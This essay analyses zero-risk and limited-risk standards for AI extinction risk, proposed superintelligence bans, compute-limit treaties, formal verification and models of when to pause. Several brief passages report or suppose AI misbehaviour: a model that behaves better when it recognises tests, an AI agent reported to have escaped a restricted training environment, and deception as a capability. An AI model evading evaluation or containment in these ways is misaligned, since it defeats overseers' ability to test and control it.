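A zero limit on risk forbids too much, so the natural alternative is a small fixed limit for each act. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith 2006) shows that this can produce contradictory verdicts. In its example, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop a skier is to shoot them. Suppose it is always wrong to shoot a skier who doesn't know about the danger, but right to shoot one who is trying to kill people.

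Nobody can be sure what the skiers know, so suppose the rule allows a shot if the chance that the skier is innocent is below 5%. If that chance is 4% for each skier, the rule allows each shot considered alone. But the chance that at least one of the two is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%, so the rule forbids shooting both. It could also forbid killing both skiers with one bullet while allowing two separate shots that kill them.

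The same thing can happen with AI. If regulators allow any model with an extinction risk below 1%, two companies can each release a model with a risk of 0.8%. Together, the models carry a risk of about 1.6%, which the regulators would have refused in a single model. A limit of zero avoids this, because two models that each carry no risk carry none together. No other fixed limit below 100% has this property.

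According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch answered Jackson and Smith in 2008 by applying the limit to each person who might be wronged. Neither skier has more than a 4% chance of dying unjustly, so shooting both is acceptable. The reply is reasonable when different acts endanger different people, but Huemer points out that it fails when the same person bears both risks. Everyone alive would bear the risk from every AI model, so the reply doesn't work for extinction risk.

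Huemer also shows that a limit on each person's risk can lead to terrible choices. A soldier can end a war by killing one man, who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, or by destroying one of ten cities, chosen at random, each with a million innocent people. If the limit is 10% per person, the soldier has to destroy a city. Such a limit also treats a 1% chance of killing everyone the same as a lottery that is certain to kill 1% of humanity, or 80 million people. Each person has a 1% chance of dying in both cases, but only the first could end the human future.

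Regulators could instead limit the total risk from all acts. Huemer objects that this would be absurd for criminal trials. Every conviction has some chance of being wrong, so as earlier convictions used up the allowance, later juries would need more and more certainty. The objection is weaker for extinction, because everybody shares the same loss and it can happen only once. American law already applies a similar rule to pesticides that harm the body in the same way.

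A limit on total risk also deals with the argument about repeated risks. The chance that at least one of several disasters happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. If all future extinction risks from AI add up to no more than 1%, the chance that AI ever causes extinction is at most 1%. But someone would have to divide the allowance among companies, countries and generations, and a company that used it all would leave none for anyone else.

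Philosophers have not agreed on how to apply an absolute rule under uncertainty. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) sets out five requirements for a satisfactory theory, finds that none of the four leading theories meets them all, and proposes another.

### Added risk and total risk

A rule about risk from AI can conflict with a rule about risk from all causes. Suppose the chance of extinction in the next century is 0.5% without advanced AI, and that a carefully built general AI would add 0.1 percentage points but remove 0.2, for example by helping to prevent engineered pandemics. A rule against any risk from AI would forbid this system even though it would lower the total risk to 0.4%.

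The table uses invented figures to compare this system with three other options. The "no net increase" rule allows any option that doesn't raise the total risk above 0.5%. The "no avoidable risk" rule allows only the option with the lowest total risk.

| Option | Risk from AI | Total risk | No risk from AI | No net increase | No avoidable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advanced AI | 0% | 0.5% | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
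| Rushed general AI | 0.3% | 0.6% | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Careful general AI | 0.1% | 0.4% | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Narrow AI for medicine | 0.02% | 0.37% | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |

If narrow AI were not an option, the rule against avoidable risk would require people to build the careful general AI. A zero limit on total risk from all causes would forbid every option in the table.

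How much the two kinds of rule differ in practice depends on how dangerous the world is without AI. The natural extinction rate is at most 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% over a century. An AI system that added 0.1 percentage points of risk could not make up for it by preventing every natural extinction, so it would have to reduce human-made dangers. One commenter on the LessWrong essay thinks the risk of literal extinction from anything except AI is "vanishingly small for the foreseeable future". If so, a rule against any net increase would be almost as strict as a rule against any risk from AI.

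In *Existential Risk and Growth*, an update of their earlier paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) emphasise the risk of standing still. They argue that if a dangerous technology already exists, further development can lower the risk by providing solutions sooner or by making societies rich enough to spend more on safety. In the earlier version, they imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The risk might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

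Besides extinction, they count any equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare, which makes the existing risk larger. Their case for faster development is also strongest if the danger comes from having a certain level of technology. If the danger comes from developing something new, they accept that stopping can lower the risk. Superintelligence could be dangerous in both ways.

Whether an AI system reduces overall risk also depends on the period considered. Suppose a system creates a 1% risk in its first year and then lowers the risk from other causes from 0.05% to 0.01% a year. The saving of 0.04 percentage points a year would take 25 years to offset the initial risk, so the system would fail a test covering ten years but pass one covering fifty. A longer period gives more weight to future generations, but it also relies on predictions that nobody can check before taking the risk.

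A moral argument also supports judging AI on the risk it adds. Many people think it is wrong to kill one innocent person even to prevent two other killings. On that view, a company might have no right to endanger everyone, even if doing so reduced another danger by more. Sven Ove Hansson, who has defended Vision Zero, offers a less absolute principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he thinks exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. The careful AI in the table would make everyone safer, but it might still fail this test if one company imposed the risk and kept most of the profits.

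### Versions that survive

A rule against any net increase in risk is coherent because people can always meet it by leaving things as they are. Its weakness is that a developer could promise large future benefits to offset a present danger. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring strong evidence for any claimed reduction in risk and counting only reductions that would not happen without the system.

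The rule against avoidable risk is more demanding, because it can forbid the existing situation when something safer is available. It is also possible to follow, since any finite set of options includes at least one with the lowest risk. But in its strict form, it would reject the cancer cure over a one-in-a-trillion risk. A more reasonable version would use the British nuclear industry's principle of making risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which would allow the cure. It would also need a separate limit on total risk to prevent many small exceptions from adding up.

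Both rules depend on comparing options, so a developer could not defend a 1% risk just by pointing out that nothing is perfectly safe. The developer would also have to show that waiting, building something narrower, or not building the system would be at least as dangerous.

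## Banning superintelligence outright

A ban on building superintelligence is a conduct ban, so enforcing it does not require an estimate of extinction risk. People who put the chance of extinction at 2% and people who put it at 90% can support the same law. They still have to agree on what the law forbids, which is difficult because superintelligence doesn't exist yet.

### The October 2025 statement

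In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American research and campaign group, called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". It wants the prohibition to last until there is both "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control. FLI's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists signatories as different as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser.

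Neither condition requires zero risk. Scientists can agree that a system is safe while expecting rare failures, as they do with airliners. Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who also signed it, recalls in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that physicists went ahead with the first nuclear test after calculating that the explosion was extremely unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. He says nobody can offer a similar assurance about superintelligence, which suggests he might accept a negligible risk if somebody could.

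The conditions are also vague. FLI did not specify which scientists count, how many must agree, or how to measure public support. In its own poll, 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the unregulated status quo. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone who didn't choose the status quo, including anyone undecided.

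### A draft treaty and several bills

The most detailed plan is a draft treaty by MIRI's technical governance team, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition, and each would have a veto. Because nobody knows how much further progress would produce superintelligence, members would stop well short of it. The treaty limits the number of arithmetic operations that a developer may use to train a new model:

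| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve, and the developer may use only listed methods |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

Owners would have to keep any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a facility open to inspection. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train them further with more than 10^23 operations. These limits would apply to systems far less capable than superintelligence. By mid-2025, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 operations.

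*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed limiting computing power, borrowing principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill on 23 September 2026 to ban superintelligence permanently. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty". *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that some employees of leading AI companies support the bill but that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

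Sanders had tried a less direct approach in March. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would halt the construction of new AI data centres. Its sponsors' summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), quotes the FLI statement in support. A construction ban is easy to enforce because large building sites are hard to hide. But it would also hold back harmless uses of AI, and a company could still train a dangerous model in an existing data centre.

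Britain also has a bill, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted by ControlAI. It would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence and would create powers to monitor and restrict work leading to it. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026 as a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government does not consider a ban the right approach. In a House of Lords debate on an international moratorium in January 2026, the minister had begun her reply with AI's "transformative potential" for the country (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

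### Defining the forbidden system

These proposals define superintelligence differently. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, for example, defines it as AI more powerful than any person, company or nation. Suppose a company trains a model that outdoes every mathematician and programmer, does most other office work about as well as an average professional, and has no realistic way to destroy humanity.

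| Definition of superintelligence | Proposed or used by | Verdict on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks | Hardin | Allowed |
| Matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks | Sanders and Casar | Probably forbidden |
| Could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity | Scher and colleagues | Allowed, unless its training broke the treaty's limits |
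| More powerful than any person, company or nation | ControlAI | Probably allowed |

The American bill is the broadest because it would cover systems that only match people. Sanders announced it on 3 September, the day OpenAI released its model Astra. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, a term that usually means AI at about human level. If Brockman was right, the bill might forbid a product already available. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive people, which today's chatbots already have. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, but a court would have to go by its wording.

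A narrower definition based on capability avoids this problem but may apply too late. Developers find out what a model can do by testing it after training, and if the campaigners are right, a finished superintelligence may be beyond anyone's control. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly but concede that nobody can confidently predict it before training.

Their definition also requires the risk estimates that a ban was supposed to avoid. To prove that a system "could" destroy humanity, a prosecutor would have to show that it had some chance of succeeding, and the court would have to decide whether a 1% chance was enough.

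Lawmakers could instead forbid anyone to *try* to build superintelligence. Many leading AI companies openly state this goal, according to the announcement of the FLI statement quoted in thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, but under such a law they could describe the same work as building better office software. A ban based on intent would also miss superintelligence built by accident. An existing treaty on blinding lasers, for example, covers only weapons "specifically designed" to blind people. The MIRI draft avoids having to prove intent by assuming that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, which in practice makes the ban a limit on computing power.

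Another approach is for the treaty to ban research on better training methods for general-purpose AI and on more efficient AI chips, but allow work on particular applications such as drug discovery. This distinction can be hard to draw in advance. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, in a paper about machine translation. An official who read it at the time might well have classed it as a harmless application.

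New methods can also fall outside an old legal definition. In 1990 Britain passed a law on embryo research, following the advice of a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock. The law defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation, which cloning does not involve. In November 2001 the High Court ruled that the law did not cover cloned embryos, and Parliament passed a separate ban on reproductive cloning within weeks. Higher courts later reversed the ruling. Lord Hunt, who called the Lords debate on superintelligence, cited Warnock's approach there as one to copy, according to Hansard.

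A large advantage of a definition based on computing power is that a developer can count the operations before training begins. But the right limit is a guess. An American bill, S. 2938, defines an advanced AI system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Congress Docket, an unofficial summary, which is 100 times the limit in the MIRI treaty. A developer could also try to evade a limit by dividing the training among many small sites, so the treaty would forbid research on how to do this.

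### Why a fixed compute limit becomes looser

The Delaney Clause became stricter as detection improved, because chemists found residues that had been in food all along. A compute limit becomes looser as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If the limit stays at 10^24 operations, developers can legally train a more capable model every year.

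After *t* years, a model trained at the limit would be as capable as one trained with 3^*t* × 10^24 operations at the start. After two years this is 9 × 10^24, more than twice what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. After a little over four years, 10^22 operations would achieve what 10^24 did originally. A cluster of 16 H100s can perform that many in about a week, and the treaty would let its owner do so without asking anyone. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, this would happen in about two and a half years.

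Regulators could keep lowering the limits to hold the forbidden level of capability constant. The ban would spread to increasingly ordinary equipment, much as the Delaney Clause came to cover smaller and smaller residues. If the limit on unmonitored chips fell by a factor of three each year, it would drop from 16 H100s to less than one in three years, and the ban would eventually cover home computers. Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to monitor those, so they propose to stop the progress by banning the research behind it.

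The FDA dealt with a similar problem in animal drugs by choosing an acceptable level of risk and working out how sensitive a test had to be. AI regulators can't yet do the equivalent, because they don't know how much computing power leads to a dangerous level of capability. Algorithms also improve unevenly. The transformer alone cut the operations needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of average progress, so a limit on computing power could become too loose before anyone noticed.

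The treaty lets its chief official change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China approve it, so either country could prevent a stricter limit from lasting longer.

### What inspectors could see

The limits on training are probably enforceable at first, because frontier models need thousands of specialised chips. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and ASML is the only supplier of a machine needed to produce them. A data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and electricity use. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect searches to become quite difficult below 100, which is well above their own limit of 16.

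Inspectors would also have to distinguish training a new model from running an old one. Training requires much faster connections between chips, so slower cables could keep a data centre from training models. This approach works only if running existing models is safe. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that those models could not yet do much to help create superintelligence. AI now writes much of the code at leading laboratories, which makes that assumption harder to defend. Inspectors might therefore need to monitor what models do as well as how developers train them.

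A ban on research would be harder to check. The leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. But millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI, and a few of them could work on a new approach with ordinary computers. The treaty relies partly on interviews and on whistleblowers, and it offers whistleblowers asylum.

The provisions for surprise inspections have a serious weakness. A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after the governing council agrees by consensus. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own sites. Both could still monitor each other with satellites and spies, as they do now.

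### Biological weapons, cloning and nuclear weapons

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty's precedents show that governments can agree to such measures but do not show that the measures will work. How well earlier bans worked depended heavily on how much people wanted the banned thing and how easily others could catch them making it.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids countries to make or keep germ weapons, but it has no inspectors, and it failed to stop the Soviet Union, which wanted the weapons and expected to get away with making them. The Soviet government signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them at supposedly civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did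 not admit to the programme until 1992. The United States, by contrast, had given up its own weapons in 1969, partly because its leaders saw little military need for them.

International rules on human reproductive cloning are even weaker. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005, and the United States has no federal ban. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and reported cloning monkeys by a similar method in 2018, but nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby. There is little demand for the procedure because it is dangerous and most people who can't conceive have better options, and a cloner would gain no lasting power over anyone else.

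Demand for superintelligence is much stronger. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Nuclear weapons are probably a closer comparison, since governments want them badly but need conspicuous factories and rare materials to build them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, and international inspectors monitor more than 700 facilities. Even so, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have built nuclear weapons. Most people regard the treaty as a success because many more countries might have built them without it. A superintelligence ban with four violations would be a failure if its supporters are right about the danger, because even one uncontrolled system could kill everyone.

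### Rivals and the risk of cheating

Opponents of a ban argue that reckless countries would carry on while careful ones stopped. Advocates largely agree that a ban in one country is not enough. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that someone else might catch up a couple of years into a pause by both countries. Casar said that some critics, including people in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

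Browne replies that Britain could ban superintelligence first and then build a coalition, since no government has an interest in a technology that nobody can control. This is true of a government that expects to lose control, but one that expects to keep it might still want the technology. Suppose a government would gain *G* from a superintelligence it controlled and lose *L* from one it didn't, and it puts the chance of control at *c*. Leaving aside the penalties for getting caught, secretly building one is worthwhile if *cG* > (1 − *c*)*L*. If the loss is nine times the gain, the government would cheat only if it were more than 90% sure of keeping control. If it expected a rival to build one anyway, it would need much less confidence, because holding back would no longer keep it safe.

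A treaty could therefore collapse if leaders disagreed about the danger, even if each would accept a ban on something they knew to be uncontrollable. Inspections would help by reducing the fear that others were cheating. The MIRI plan also relies on sanctions and, as a last resort, on unspecified action to "disrupt" a forbidden project, which could start a conflict between nuclear powers.

Some people who take the danger seriously want to start with smaller steps than a ban. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised Sanders and Casar but called for "a more measured approach". Representative Ro Khanna wanted an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. Such steps could come before a ban, and Scher and colleagues also suggest starting with measures to build confidence. But they object to waiting for clearer signs of danger, because chips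 will spread and governments may build secret data centres, making a later ban harder to enforce. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published in Time magazine, Miotti (2026) likewise urges governments not to wait for "another warning shot".

### Lost benefits and constitutional limits

A ban would also sacrifice some of AI's benefits even if everybody obeyed it. Advocates answer that narrow AI can provide most of what people want, and Casar said he was excited about medical breakthroughs. The ban in the FLI statement would allow a great deal of further progress because it covers only superintelligence. The much more restrictive MIRI treaty would stop companies from training new general-purpose models as large as those of 2025, even though some of the new models would be both useful and safe. Scher and colleagues accept this loss in exchange for a wide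 safety margin.

The data-centre bill would affect even more activities. The industry's trade group told the Washington Examiner that a moratorium would "eliminate hundreds of thousands of high-wage jobs" and raise costs for families. The group has an interest in giving a high figure, but a construction ban would certainly reduce building jobs and local tax revenue.

Critics also worry about the power that a ban would give to governments, which would track chips and question researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that without a ban, as few as one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That is a good reason to fear the present course if control is possible, but an authoritarian government could still use its monitoring powers against researchers it disliked for other reasons.

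In the United States, the research ban would face the most serious constitutional challenge. The treaty would forbid people to publish or teach certain methods, and the First Amendment protects both activities. The advocates point out that since 1946, American law has treated some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine The Progressive from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. Signing a treaty would not solve the problem, because a treaty cannot override constitutional rights.

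Limits on equipment are easier to defend. The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take private property for public use if it pays fair compensation. Under the treaty, companies could usually keep their chips and accept inspectors. Compensating companies for chips that had to stand idle could still be expensive.

A criminal ban must also be clear about what it forbids. A developer facing 20 years in prison could argue that nobody can tell when a model "matches" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks. A limit of 10^24 operations would be much easier to defend on this point, but officials would have to keep revising it as algorithms improved.

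## Whether a zero-risk standard means an indefinite halt

A literal zero-risk standard would stop AI development permanently, because no developer could ever show that a system met it. A ban on superintelligence that lasts until scientists agree it is safe could eventually end, and it would still allow narrower systems. Whether either halt would be worthwhile depends largely on how much safer AI would become during it.

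### What testing can show

Tests of AI models, like tests on rats, cannot show that a risk is zero. If a model goes through *n* independent trials without failing, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a developer needs about three million trials without a failure.

Even that rate can be too high for a popular product. A model given a billion tasks a day would fail about 1,000 times a day. The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use. A model that recognises tests and behaves better during them could pass all three million trials and then fail in its first week of use.

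Developers cannot test extinction directly, so they test the steps that might lead to it. Suppose an AI system has three safeguards, each of which fails at most once in 1,000 attempts. If they fail independently, all three fail together at most once in a billion attempts. If a single trick defeats all of them, they could fail together as often as once in 1,000 attempts. Testing each safeguard separately would not show which case applies.

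Engineers in other fields sometimes use zero-tolerance standards that they can check. Ziosi and colleagues cite the safety goal that "no single failure shall cause loss of life". An engineer can work out what happens if each part of a machine breaks without knowing how often it breaks. The goal still permits deaths when two parts fail at once. Applying it to AI would also require a fairly complete list of the ways a system can fail, which nobody has for frontier models.

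### What a proof can show

Some researchers hope to replace testing with mathematical proof. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Stuart Russell, proposed a system with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that, according to the world model, the AI meets the specification. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so an untrusted AI could write the proof and a simple program could check it.

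Formal verification, the use of machine-checked proofs, already works for some software. In 2009 Australian researchers proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, did exactly what its specification required. Verifying its roughly 8,700 lines of code took about 20 person-years. By late 2026 AI models could write many such proofs themselves, so verification took far less human labor.

Proofs about neural networks are much more limited. In 2017 researchers at Stanford verified some properties of small networks designed to prevent aircraft collisions. They proved, for example, that one network would advise a strong right turn if another aircraft was near and approaching from the left. Each network had 300 neurons, while frontier models have many billions of adjustable values. A bigger obstacle may be specifying what to prove. The researchers could define "from the left" as a range of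 angles, but nobody has written a comparable definition of harming humanity.

A proof also holds only if its assumptions about the world are right. The proof of seL4 assumed that the hardware worked as described, so it did not cover Meltdown, a flaw in many processors that let ordinary programs read protected memory. After researchers disclosed the flaw in 2018, seL4's developers had to add a defence for the affected chips, although the proof contained no error.

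A proof that an AI system cannot cause extinction depends on the world model it uses. If there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important, the real risk could be as high as 1%, and the developer would fail a zero-risk standard even with a flawless proof. Dalrymple and colleagues do not promise zero risk either, since their framework allows probabilistic guarantees. Their approach looks most promising for narrow systems, such as an insulin pump controller, whose surroundings are simple enough to describe well.

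### When a developer cannot rule out a danger

In May 2025 Anthropic had to decide how to handle a new model, Claude Opus 4, whose danger it could neither confirm nor rule out. Its policy required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. In one trial of planning how to acquire a biological weapon, people who used the model scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet.

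Anthropic said it had not established that Claude Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but could not clearly rule this out the way it had for every earlier model. It released Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards, including filters to block help with such weapons and tighter security against theft of the model. On the same day, it released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, without these safeguards because it thought it could rule out the danger for that model.

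The decision put part of the burden of proof on the developer, since doubt was enough to trigger precautions. Under a zero-risk standard, the same doubt would have blocked the release. The remaining doubt about Sonnet 4 would have blocked its release too, because "ruling out" a danger in practice means judging it unlikely enough to disregard. Anthropic also made this judgement itself, and a company under commercial pressure may be too quick to rule something out.

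### Which kinds of zero require a halt

| Standard | Effect on superintelligence | Effect on narrower AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI system may carry any probability of causing extinction | Permanent halt | Permanent halt, if applied literally |
| No superintelligence may carry any such probability | Permanent halt | Continues |
| Nobody may build superintelligence, with no exceptions | Permanent halt | Continues |
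| Nobody may build it until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Halt until both conditions hold | Continues |
| No release if testers find a dangerous ability | Halt for any model that fails | The same |
| No net increase in extinction risk | Halt until the expected reduction in other risks is large enough | Continues if it adds no net risk |
| Zero as a long-term goal | No halt | Continues |

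A conditional halt could still last indefinitely if research never produced a convincing safety case, and the ban in the fourth row would then have the same effect as the one in the third. But scientists could try to meet the conditions in the fourth row, whereas no discovery could satisfy either of the first two standards.

A rule that lets narrow AI continue also has to cover combinations of systems as well as individual models. If engineers combined a system for biology, one for programming and one for planning, the result might be as general as the systems the rule forbids.

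### Lives lost by waiting

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 62 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a fifth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to about 12 million deaths. That is about 0.15% of the eight billion people alive, so a one-year halt would save lives on balance if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than 0.15 percentage points.

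This calculation probably overstates the harm of halting only the development of superintelligence, because narrower AI could still find some of the cures. It also leaves out everyone who might be born later.

A halt would also prolong other dangers that AI might have reduced, but a short halt would add little risk. If the chance of extinction from all other causes were 0.5% a century, a ten-year delay would expose people to a risk of about 0.05%, even if AI would have removed those dangers completely. A permanent halt would leave people exposed to them indefinitely.

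### A model of growth and extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), by the economist Charles Jones, examines when to stop using a dangerous technology. In its simplest model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate of *g* a year but carries a constant yearly chance *δ* of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to run AI before stopping permanently, which ends both the growth and the danger.

One more year of AI is worthwhile as long as the benefit of the extra consumption outweighs the added risk to life. This is true while *v* < *g*/*δ*, where *g* is that year's growth in consumption from AI, *δ* is the added risk of death, and *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones starts *v* at about 6, based on how much Americans pay to avoid small risks of death. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra income less.

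Suppose AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Society should then stop when *v* reaches 10. If the value of consumption rises with its logarithm, *v* increases by 0.1 a year and reaches 10 after 40 years. By then consumption is 55 times as high, but the cumulative chance of extinction is one in three. If extra consumption loses value faster (a risk-aversion measure of 2 instead of 1), society should stop after about four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a 4% cumulative chance of extinction.

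At a yearly risk of 2%, *g*/*δ* is only 5, so society should never start. The cutoff is about 1.7% a year (10% divided by 6). Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% over a decade, or roughly 1% a year, is below that cutoff but close enough that a modest change in the assumptions could reverse the answer.

Longer lives change the result much more than higher incomes do. Jones found that if AI also halved death rates, people might accept an extinction risk of around 25% even when extra consumption meant little to them. They would be exchanging one risk of death for another, so the declining value of money would matter less.

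The basic model cannot represent a pause. Its yearly risk never changes, so nobody learns anything by waiting, and society has no reason to stop and start again later. The model therefore shows how much risk the benefits might justify, but not whether people could get the same benefits with less risk by waiting.

### Nick Bostrom on timing

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered only people alive now. He compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, because if nobody builds it, everyone alive will eventually die of something else.

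In his simplest calculation, people have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy young adult, they could expect about 1,400 years. Building it would then increase average life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

Waiting can still be better than building it immediately if safety research is reducing the danger quickly, because delay then improves the chance of surviving. At current death rates, the average person has about a 0.8% chance of dying each year, so on this view another year's delay is worthwhile roughly when it lowers the extinction risk by more than that. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

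The surgery comparison leaves out consent, since a patient can refuse an operation but nobody could opt out of the risk from superintelligence. An 80-year-old might gladly take a gamble that would be terrible for a healthy child. The 97% figure also depends on superintelligence nearly ending death from disease and ageing, which is far from certain.

Bostrom's choice to count only living people matters even more. In a 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, he gave equal weight to the enormous number of people who might live in the future, and therefore argued that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. His conclusions in the two papers are very different mainly because he counted different people, so better data about AI could not settle the disagreement.

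### The value of keeping the choice open

Unlike extinction, a halt is reversible. Suppose superintelligence has a 90% chance of being safe and a 10% chance of killing everyone, and ten years of research would reveal which. Let *B* be the benefit if it is safe and *L* the loss if it is not. Building it now is worth 0.9*B* − 0.1*L* on average. If the delay reduces the benefit by a tenth, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.9*B*, or 0.81*B*, with no loss to subtract because nobody would build it after a bad result. Waiting is better whenever *L* is more than 0.9 times *B*.

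That advantage disappears if the research reveals nothing. A halt should therefore protect safety research, including experiments on existing models. Some of that work is hard to separate from making AI more capable, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

Competition is the main practical objection to waiting. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He also rejects zero as a standard, since "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero". But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

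In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work will make the risks small. That weakens the promise to stop, because Amodei hasn't explained what evidence would change his mind.

A single company can halt development for a short time. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a restricted training environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months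 apart. If they are that close, a company that stopped alone for a year would probably lose its lead and some of its influence over how others develop AI. A joint halt would largely avoid this problem, provided everyone could check that the others had stopped.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

Amodei instead proposes slowing the improvement of AI so that safety work can keep up. He is particularly worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better models with little human involvement. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days for legislation.

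If a company trained four such models a year, a 14-day rule would keep the newest one out of this research for 56 days a year. A 60- to 90-day wait would keep it out for 240 to 360 days, which might remove most of the advantage of using new models to build their successors. The company could still use its older models during each wait.

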